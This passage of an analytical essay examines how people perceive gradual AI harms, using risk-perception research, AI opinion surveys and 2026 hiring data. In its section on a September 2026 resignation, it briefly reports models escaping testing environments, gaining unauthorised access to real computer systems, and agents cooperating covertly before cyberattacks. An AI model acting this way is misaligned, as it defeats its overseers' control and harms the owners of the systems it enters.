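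Even when a harm is delayed in both senses, a higher unknown score need not mean more worry. The 2013 loadings give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a hazard's delay rating rises by one standard deviation and its other ratings stay the same, its scores change by

unknown: 0.83 ÷ 4.23 ≈ +0.20
dread: −0.18 ÷ 3.31 ≈ −0.05

where each loading is divided by the variance its factor accounts for. Perceived risk in that survey rose with dread and fell about as strongly with the unknown score, so both changes go with slightly *lower* perceived risk. Delay appears to conflict with Gilbert's account only if a high unknown score makes people worry, and the evidence for that is weak.

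Delay had little or no link to perceived risk in either the older or the newer ratings. Gilbert's claim about delay is still compatible with those ratings, because they measure concern and his claim is about alarm, but it has little direct support.

### Changes that people miss, and changes they get used to

Gilbert gives two examples of slow change, which differ in whether people notice it. If the hum of a refrigerator rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody would notice. Drivers in Los Angeles did notice traffic getting much denser over a few decades, but they only grumbled about an increase that Gilbert thinks would have shut down the city if it had come in a single day. In the NPR interview, he made a similar point about Miami Beach, where people respond to an extra inch of water a year by building higher roads.

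This difference affects what could make people react. A recording of last month's hum, played next to today's, would reveal the change at once. Drivers already know that traffic is worse, so they would learn little from a graph, and they no longer judge traffic by the old conditions. Staff who approve an AI system's recommendations on benefit claims could be in either position. Some may not have noticed that they now read less of each file, while others know it and consider it normal.

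The best-known experiments on gradual change in other people's conduct come from Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They cite vision research by Simons, which found that people often miss gradual changes in front of their eyes, and propose that something similar happens when behaviour slowly gets worse.

In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more, but one in ten approvals would be checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was outside that range.

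Half the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that climbed by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds, but participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents, so participants who recognised the inflation had almost no financial reason to approve it.

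A second study, with 74 people, tested whether the gradual rise had changed what participants believed. After 12 rounds, they estimated the amount in the jar themselves and were paid only if they came within 10% of the true amount. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. The gradual group seemed to have been partly deceived, although they did not believe the jar held $14.

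These results would be the strongest experimental support for Gilbert's abruptness cue, but they no longer deserve much weight because a direct replication of a representative study from the paper did not confirm the original results. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, described it on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. In his statement, last updated in February 2025, he wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims, that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he had never had the raw data. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* describes evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Gino has denied wrongdoing, and those allegations do not cover the 2009 experiments.

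By contrast, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments on people's own conduct, in which participants were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act if they got the chance straight away than if they had first engaged in minor corruption. This makes it unsafe to assume that small steps always take people further than one large step would. It does not refute the idea that people accept gradual decline in others, because committing an offence is different from tolerating someone else's.

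The abruptness cue has some support from research on vision but very little from research on social judgement. Someone writing a cue profile can therefore say with some confidence that a harm is slow, but with much less confidence that its slowness keeps people calm.

### Three Mile Island and signal value

An event can cause a large public reaction even if it does little physical damage. In 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released some radioactivity. Kasperson and colleagues considered it unlikely that anyone would die as a result, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues suggest it may even have increased concern about chemical manufacturing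 and genetic engineering.

They explain reactions like this partly by signal value, the extent to which people see an event as a sign that a hazard is worse or less controlled than they thought. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little public concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already understand how trains crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may suggest that the people in charge do not understand the technology and that worse accidents will follow.

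A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why such a reaction can be sensible. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new type of plant is badly designed. A bad design would have an accident in one year out of ten, and a good design in one year out of a hundred. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the design is bad becomes

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.53

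After a first accident, the expected chance of another in the following year rises from about 2% to about 6%, even if the first hurt nobody. Another train wreck would barely change the estimate for railways, because people have more than a century of wrecks to go by.

In Slovic's 1987 article, accidents had more signal value, meaning people judged them to be stronger warnings, when the hazard was high on dread and unknown. The unknown factor may therefore matter more after an accident than before one. Being new and poorly understood does little to make a hazard seem risky before an accident, but it leaves people with few past events to compare the first accident with.

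### How a signal spreads or fades

Kasperson and colleagues describe how a risk event comes to have a large or small effect. Information about the event passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each can strengthen or weaken the message before passing it on. They propose seven main steps, illustrated here by a woman whose local newspaper reports that solvent has leaked from a waste site.

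1. Filtering: she notices the report among the day's other news.
2. Decoding: she works out that the solvent has spread beyond the fence.
3. Processing: she judges how serious this is, perhaps by recalling a worse leak elsewhere.
4. Attaching values: she decides that the operator should have prevented it.
5. Checking with others: her neighbours agree with her or tell her not to worry.
6. Forming an intention: she decides to put up with the risk or to oppose it.
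7. Acting: alone or in a group, she ignores the risk, accepts it or tries to change it.

Kasperson and colleagues expect a message to have more effect if it gets a lot of coverage, experts dispute the facts, the reports are dramatic, or the words have frightening associations. The public's response then has effects of its own, such as lower house prices, new regulations and lost trust, and other people react to those in turn. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, French producers of the cheese were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, and their sales suffered too.

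A strong response can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although stopping and starting are the riskiest phases of operation.

Social processes can also weaken a response, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all of which did well-documented harm but attracted fairly little public interest. Most of these hazards kill people separately and without much drama, so a gradual AI harm seems more likely to draw a weak response, as they did, than a strong one like the response to Three Mile Island.

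The framework is better at describing reactions than at predicting them. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework and presented the seven steps as hypotheses. Because every step can strengthen or weaken the response, almost any outcome would fit. They also reject the idea of a true level of risk that society then distorts, so it is unclear what amplification should be measured against, though their examples use technical estimates as the baseline.

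### Whether a slow harm can have a signal event

Diffuse AI harms may never produce an event that acts as a signal, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The bombing had a date, photographs and survivors who could describe what had happened to them. It gave people something specific to fear and politicians something specific to prevent. AI has no equivalent, and if human oversight erodes through thousands of small decisions, there may never be a single event that marks the loss.

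Someone who accepts this argument would try to make the harm specific without waiting for a catastrophe, for example by drawing attention to a particular safety audit that a named official waived. Artists and writers could help too. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* made nuclear war imaginable through one family's last months, and Svetlana Alexievich recorded the testimony of people who lived through the Chernobyl disaster. This work is slow, and even with Hiroshima as a reference point, the first treaty to limit nuclear testing came only in 1963.

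Some technologies have become safer without public alarm. Airlines, for example, cut their accident rate by investigating crashes and encouraging crews to report near misses without fear of punishment. But the crews could see what had gone wrong, and the airlines wanted to fix it. Neither condition is guaranteed when the harm is hard to see or consists of companies gaining power.

Hiroshima also shows that a slow harm can become frightening when it is connected to a sudden one. Radiation sickness was invisible at first, and some people who had seemed unhurt fell ill days or weeks after the explosion. Survivors examined their skin for signs of it, and although the effects were delayed, everyone knew the day of the exposure.

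The pessimistic argument is weaker if a signal event does not have to be a disaster. Kasperson and colleagues define risk events to include routine releases of pollution, the discovery of contamination and reports that people have been exposed. They give five examples of events that could have high signal value.

| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| A report finds that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
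| Regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted |
| The news reports that pollution has spread beyond a waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute whether a study of disease is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard |
| Regulators say that a contaminant in drinking water carries only a very low risk | The managers do not care about the people harmed, or do not understand effects that build up over time |

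None of the five is an accident. Kasperson and colleagues used them as illustrations and did not measure how people reacted to them. Still, ozone depletion is a precedent for a slow harm with a signal event. Nobody could see the ozone layer thinning, and the gases responsible came from a vast number of everyday products, but reports of the thinning appeared on particular days. The Montreal Protocol restricted the gases in 1987.

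Ozone depletion was an easier case than most AI harms are likely to be. Scientists could measure the ozone and trace the damage to a small group of chemicals. A report can turn a gradual AI harm into news only if somebody has tracked the trend long enough to show that it is real, and has ruled out other causes well enough to persuade people who would rather not believe it.

### The resignation of September 2026

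The second event in the table is a resignation for reasons of conscience. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). Millions of people viewed the posts (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

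The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter (2026) described the resignation in a headline as propelling AI risk "into the Public Eye". The OECD listed the resignation, which had injured nobody, in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, 2026).

The signal was credible because Coxon had seen the companies from the inside and gave up a job to speak. Its credibility had little to do with physical damage. His message also had cues that AI risk often lacks. It identified people who were responsible, accused them of taking an immoral gamble with other people's lives, and described a race already under way.

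But the public had other reasons to worry. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The three issues of the AI Safety Newsletter before the one on Coxon led with those escapes, with covert cooperation between OpenAI's agents before cyberattacks, and with AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.

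The resignation therefore shows that attention can surge without a disaster that day, but not that it can surge without any earlier incidents. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage can stir up fears people already have, and the summer's news may have given people such fears. Without the escapes, the same posts might have reached far fewer people.

It is also unclear how much alarm the attention reflected, since people view posts out of curiosity as well as fear. Later issues of the newsletter led with the start of a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, an accord between six AI companies and the White House, and midterm elections that favoured candidates who backed regulation. These events all followed the resignation, but their order alone does not show that the resignation caused them.

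The main limitation for gradual harms is that Coxon's warning was about an extremely abrupt threat, systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". An insider who resigned over a slow harm might be just as credible, but their story would be much less frightening.

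## How people have rated AI risks so far

Most surveys so far have found more worry about AI taking jobs than about AI wiping out humanity, which is the opposite of what we would expect if slow, undramatic harms left people calm. However, their questions differ greatly, and none of these surveys had people rate job loss, epistemic decline and agency loss on dread, control and newness.

### AI as one hazard on a list

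The Basel Risk Norms include ratings of artificial intelligence on all nine classic scales, but the article by Hussain and colleagues reports patterns across the whole list of risks, not AI's own scores. Those scores would be weak evidence about gradual AI harms because data collection ended on 10 October 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT, so few participants would have used a chatbot like today's.

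The entries are also one or two words long. A participant asked whether death from "artificial intelligence" is immediate or delayed had to decide what AI might do to people. One person might have pictured an armed robot and another a lost job, and the average would combine their answers.

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. Participants rated seven digital hazards on eight of the nine classic qualities. In place of the catastrophic scale, they judged whether few or many people are exposed. The researchers averaged five of the ratings into a dread score and the other four into an unknown score. Figures below are out of 7.

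| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing personal information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Of the seven hazards Carbone and colleagues studied, generative AI had by far the highest unknown score, about two standard deviations above the average, but the second-lowest perceived risk. They place it in the part of their map where both dread and unknown are high, although its dread score was almost exactly average for the seven hazards.

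Participants who gave AI a higher dread score also tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who gave it a higher unknown score did not (−0.05). Older hazards show the same pattern. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their ratings. Even the group with the most self-rated expertise in cybersecurity rated AI as less well understood than the other six hazards, giving it an unknown score of 4.07, compared with 1.98 to 2.93 for the others.

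AI's low risk rating may be partly due to how the questionnaire defined each risk. It described phishing and the two kinds of theft as the work of criminals, but described generative AI as a technology that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. Participants were therefore comparing a tool with several crimes. They did not rate deepfakes, lost jobs or anything else the tool might cause.

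### Seventy-one things AI might do

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues showed 1,100 people, chosen to represent the German population, short statements about specific outcomes AI might bring about within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a set of 71, so about 230 people rated each statement.

Participants judged how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. They also asked about harm to society, but dropped that question because the answers correlated so closely with those on personal risk (0.93).

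The next table lists the statements closest to the three gradual harms, with extinction for comparison. The matches are a matter of judgement, because Brauner and colleagues did not set out to measure these harms.

| In ten years, AI … | Closest harm | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | Job loss | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
| threatens my professional future | Job loss | −18 | 15 | −20 | −28 |
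| controls what messages we receive | Epistemic decline | 52 | 56 | −18 | −41 |
| makes society lazy | Epistemic decline | 27 | 38 | −22 | −36 |
| makes political decisions | Agency loss | −17 | 63 | −31 | −50 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | Agency loss | 34 | 53 | −10 | −29 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | Agency loss | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | None | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
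| Average of all 71 statements | | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

People rated nearly all of these outcomes as riskier than the average statement. The statements about agency loss ranked near the top of the whole list, where misuse by criminals scored 68. But the statements describe end results and leave out how fast they arrive. A participant could have imagined AI coming to make political decisions through twenty years of small delegations or through one new law.

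Perceived risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the differences in how positively people rated the 71 statements. Benefit counted for more, with a standardised weight of 0.67 compared with −0.49 for risk. In a comparison of people rather than statements, benefit had about twice the weight of risk.

If benefits shape people's judgements in this way, a gradual harm that comes with a useful product may meet little resistance even from people who see the risk. The ratings are consistent with that idea but can't establish it, because each participant answered all the questions about a statement together, and a single overall feeling could have produced all the answers. A figure as high as 96% makes that explanation more plausible, since separate judgements are rarely so closely related.

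Brauner and colleagues present their work as an application of the psychometric paradigm. Participants rated many statements, as in other psychometric studies, but not on any of the nine classic scales, so there are no ratings for dread, control, newness or delay. The ratings can be used to rank AI outcomes by perceived risk, but not to place them on the dread and unknown dimensions.

### How AI researchers answered

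In a second article, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared how the German public and 119 academic AI researchers rated the same statements. On average, the researchers considered the developments more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). The researchers gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk in their overall judgements.

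| In ten years, AI … | Likely: public | Likely: researchers | Risky: public | Risky: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | −28 | 15 | −13 |
| makes society lazy | 27 | −4 | 38 | 10 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |

Each researcher rated only 15 statements, so each statement received about 25 researcher ratings and has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. Only the widest gaps between the researchers and the public are reliable, such as those over the likelihood of extinction and of losing control. The two groups gave similar ratings for the risk and likelihood of job loss but disagreed about whether it would be bad. The public rated the destruction of many jobs at −34, and the researchers rated it at 3, close to neutral.

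The researchers surveyed were not a representative sample. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 people, partly through their own contacts, and most participants worked in Germany. The survey also predates 2026, when warnings from inside AI companies became much more prominent, so the views of the researchers surveyed on loss of control may have changed.

### More worry about jobs than about extinction

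The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments by a team that included the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about benefits.

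The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but participants were still much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found that it does not. Because the headlines were assigned at random, the experiments are good evidence of the headlines' effects, but they are weaker evidence of why job losses worried people more than extinction, since the two differ in many ways.

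Other surveys have had similar results. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Elsey and Moss, in which Americans worried more about concrete problems such as job loss than about threats to human existence. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the organisation Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible effects of AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Selected items ranked as follows.

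| Rank | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals |
| 3 | Use by authoritarian governments and other powerful groups to control people |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI systems |
| 12 | People passing off AI work as their own |
| 13 | Superintelligence |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content |
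| 15 | Relationships with AI companions |
| 16 | Suffering by AI systems |

The concerns closest to the three gradual harms all ranked above superintelligence, which was described to participants as something that could shape civilisation in ways harmful to humanity. Many items next to each other in the ranking were too close to separate statistically. Suffering by AI systems was clearly the lowest, and a smaller gap separated the top three concerns from the bottom twelve.

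These results fit poorly with a simple reading of the dread factor. Human extinction would be fatal, catastrophic, involuntary and beyond anyone's control, whereas losing a job is not usually fatal. If perceived risk depended mainly on those qualities, people should rate extinction well above job loss.

### Why catastrophe might rank lower

One possible explanation is that present harms are more immediate, which would fit Gilbert's theory because immediacy is one of his four alarm cues. But immediacy alone can't explain the American ranking, and a harm apparently also has to seem serious to cause more worry. Low-quality AI content, AI companions and students handing in AI essays were all part of ordinary life by October 2025, yet people worried about them roughly as much as they worried about superintelligence, or less.

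People may also worry less about catastrophe because they think it is unlikely. The German ratings give this explanation some support. Participants thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, and they rated that risk slightly lower than the risk of AI destroying many jobs (42 against 49). When they had to assume that each development came true, they judged extinction to be worse than the job losses (−43 against −34). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

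Other answers in the same survey count against it. Participants thought AI making political decisions was about as unlikely as AI destroying humanity, yet they rated it 21 points riskier. Across all 71 statements, perceived likelihood had almost no relationship with perceived risk (a correlation of 0.15). Research on chatbots gives it more support. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Tolsdorf and others in which people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except misinformation and unhelpful answers. Misinformation was also the top concern in the Clearer Thinking survey.

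Quick ratings may also fail to reflect how large a harm is. Even assuming it happened, the German public rated the destruction of humanity at −43, milder than the −66 it gave to criminals misusing AI, though hardly anyone can believe that crime is worse than extinction. The researchers, who may have taken the statement more literally, rated extinction at −81. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that short statements capture quick, intuitive reactions instead of careful assessments. Some of the apparent lack of worry about catastrophe may therefore come from people who do not see it as a real possibility and do not stop to imagine it when asked to in a survey.

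The remaining explanation is that these surveys measured concern, whereas Gilbert's cues are supposed to produce alarm. The University of Zurich calls present risks "more alarming" in its headline, but in the experiments, as it describes them, people said how worried they were. Someone can be very worried about job losses when answering a survey and not think about them again for a month.

In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of participants reported high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. Travis M. found that 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, while only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Much of the reported concern may therefore be a judgement about where society is heading, with little feeling of personal threat. This evidence is indirect, because people can also feel strongly about what happens to others,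 and none of these surveys tested whether participants felt anything before the questions prompted them. The distinction between concern and alarm is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it on these harms.

All three explanations could be partly right, and under any of them a harm can worry people a great deal without being deadly, catastrophic or abrupt. The absence of those cues is therefore a poor reason to predict low *concern* about a gradual AI harm. It might still predict a lack of alarm, as Gilbert claimed.

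The order of concerns may also have changed since the German, Italian, Zurich and Clearer Thinking ratings, which all date from 2025 or earlier. By September 2026, most Americans polled by Quinnipiac said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI.

### A general worry about AI

People who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about the others. Across the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey, the average correlation between any two was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variance in people's answers. These two figures are nearly the same fact. If every pair of k items has the same correlation r, the first factor accounts for a share of the variance equal to

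(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k = (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.51

This factor comes from comparing people, whereas dread and unknown come from comparing hazards by their average ratings, so it is not a version of either. Someone who is very worried about deepfakes is probably also more worried than average about job loss. People may still not consider the two equally serious, because the correlations could be high even if everyone ranked deepfakes first. Some of the correlation may also reflect how people use rating scales, since a person who habitually picks high numbers will appear worried about everything.

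A strong general factor makes it harder to study one gradual harm on its own. If people who fear agency loss also support regulation, their general unease about AI could be the cause. A researcher would have to measure their other AI concerns too and check whether fear of agency loss still predicted support for regulation among people with the same overall level of worry.

Travis M. also tested whether fuller descriptions made people more concerned. About half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer text with examples. The text on superintelligence warned of the end of all life on earth, and the one on job elimination described the Luddites and Amazon's cashierless shops. The longer texts raised average concern by only 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. With about 200 people in each group, the study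 could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had settled views, since 74% said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. If so, describing a gradual harm more vividly may not make people much more worried about it. News that the harm had happened might have more effect, but the experiment did not test that.

### The missing study

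Researchers have rated AI on the classic scales and asked people about separate AI harms, but they have not yet rated those harms on the scales.

| Source | What people rated | Classic scales used |
|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | "Artificial intelligence" as one entry | All nine |
| Carbone and colleagues | Generative AI as one hazard | Eight of the nine |
| Brauner and colleagues | 71 possible developments | None |
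| University of Zurich | Present harms and catastrophic risks | None reported |
| Travis M. | 16 concerns | None |
| Li and colleagues | Failures of an AI chatbot | None |

In a survey, Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, based on real incidents. Participants generally recognised failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. This suggests that observability affects which AI problems people know about, though knowing about a problem is different from considering it risky.

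The wider literature does not fill the gap either. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies, mainly on health, consumer behaviour and finance. It identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as key influences on perceived risk, but finds little systematic research on how people come to see AI as risky.

The missing study would not need to be large. For the Basel norms, 2,360 people each rated 20 of 1,004 assorted risks on every scale, or about 47 ratings per risk on each scale. That was enough for a reliability of 0.95, meaning that a new group of the same size would give very similar averages. At the same rate, a list of 30 AI harms would need about 70 participants (30 × 47 ÷ 20). The real number would be higher, because AI harms resemble one another more than the Basel risks do, and similar items take more ratings to tell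 apart.

The wording would be harder to get right. The researchers would have to replace the questions about death and describe how each harm unfolds as well as how it ends. They could write two versions of each harm with the same total damage. In one, a country's firms stop hiring graduates over ten years. In the other, they dismiss the same number of young employees in a single month. If different people rated the two versions, any difference in dread would be much easier to attribute to speed. Until someone runs such a study, the dread and unknown entries in a cue profile for job loss, epistemic decline or agency loss will be mostly inferred.

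## Job loss

Job loss is the most familiar of the three gradual harms. Most adults have lost a job or know somebody who has, and they can picture unpaid rent more easily than a decline in a society's judgement. No one has asked people to rate job loss on the classic scales, so every entry in this cue profile is inferred, and the last column gives the reason.

| Quality | Does job loss have it? | Inferred from |
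|---|---|---|
| Gut-level dread | Not known | Nobody has asked, and no rated hazard is close enough |
| Fatal consequences | Lacks | Losing a job does not in itself kill |
| Catastrophic potential | Partly | One employer can dismiss thousands in a day, but most losses are scattered |
| Lack of control | Partly | Workers can retrain or apply elsewhere, but they cannot create a vacancy |
| Involuntary exposure | Has | The employer decides |
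| Unfair distribution | Has | Young workers have lost ground in exposed jobs while older ones have not |
| Threat to future generations | Partly | Fewer junior posts would affect each new group of school and college leavers |
| Unobservable effects | Partly | Anyone can see unemployment, but nobody sees a vacancy that never opened |
| Delayed effects | Partly | Dismissal hurts at once, while a missed first job may hold someone back for years |
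| Not known to those exposed | Partly | Dismissed staff get a reason, and unsuccessful applicants often do not |
| Not known to science | Has | Economists dispute how much of the loss AI has caused |
| Newness | Partly | Machines have replaced workers for centuries, but seldom in office jobs like these |
| Intentional | Partly | An employer chooses to cut staff, usually to save money and not to hurt them |
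| Immoral | Partly | Many people object to dismissing loyal staff, but few to leaving a post empty |
| Immediate | Has | The losses, whatever their cause, are already under way |
| Abrupt | Partly | A mass layoff is sudden and a hiring slowdown is not |

Job loss most clearly fits two components of dread, involuntary exposure and unfair distribution, but these have the weakest evidence behind them. It lacks fatal consequences, the component most closely tied to gut-level dread, and only partly fits catastrophic potential and lack of control. It would probably score no higher than average on dread in a list of classic hazards.

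Threat to future generations was the best predictor of dread in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, and it could raise the dread score for job loss. A parent may be calm about her own job but afraid that her son may never start a career, though it may take a campaigner or journalist to bring out that fear.

"Partly" appears often in the table because the answer depends on how the job is lost. People can identify when a layoff happened, who was harmed and which manager made the decision, but they can't identify any of these when an employer never advertises a job.

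### Where the jobs are going missing

Most of the evidence from 2026 points to reduced hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and followed employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026.

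Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would have been 1.10 times its starting level. It was 0.89 times that level, and

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so employment was 19% lower than it would have been. This does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in occupations that are less exposed. The same measure stood at 15% in July 2025, so the gap has widened, but slowly.

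The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, meanwhile, grew by about 10%. A graduate can do little about this difference, because experience seems to protect older workers and she needs a first job to get it.

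This barely shows up in national totals. Employment across the whole ADP sample rose by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

French data show a similar pattern. According to a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 hires a year. Yet *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that total employment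 did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Hiring can fall without headcount falling if fewer people leave. In the most exposed French occupations, the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23%. If a firm that wants to keep 100 staff loses 20 a year, it hires 20 replacements. If only 15 leave, it hires 15, and five applicants miss out even though the firm has not cut any jobs. The result for those applicants is the same as if the jobs had been cut, but the loss is harder to see because no desks are left empty.

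### A visible loss with a disputed cause

Economists agree more about the fall in hiring than about what caused it. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is premature to blame AI, because the jobs AI can do are largely the ones people can do from home, and remote work spread at about the same time. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, disputed the first version of the Stanford study as soon as it appeared.

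Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Before adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, reduced the relative decline to about 15 points. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree reduced it to 9. Adjusting for remote work, degree share and interest rates together reduced it to 8, which could not be reliably distinguished from zero.

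The education result is hard to interpret. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so if the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, a comparison that doesn't adjust for education would overstate AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Payroll data alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect.

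Government records give some support to this pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of early-career workers fell 12% over ten quarters in the industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. This makes it less likely that the Stanford result is a quirk of ADP's clients, though it doesn't rule out causes other than AI.

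Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. In an earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown regardless of a job's exposure to AI, but they could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

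The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people in those occupations lost or left jobs about as often as anyone else. But it dates the start of this change to 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) concludes that a weak economy is the main cause of the overall fall in job advertisements, but that AI caused a shift from younger to older workers in AI-related fields.

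The dispute over whether AI causes job loss would probably raise job loss on the unknown factor. A respondent who had read about these studies could reasonably choose a number near the "not known" end when asked how precisely science knows the risk. An unemployed graduate might do the same when asked how well people like her understand it. Both would be unsure what caused her unemployment, though neither would doubt that she is out of work.

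That higher score should have little effect on how risky people think job loss is, because unknown ratings are only weakly linked to perceived risk. The dispute matters more for blame. A graduate who suspects her own applications are the problem may be angry only with herself. The intentional and immoral cues will affect her only if she believes somebody chose to give the work to AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

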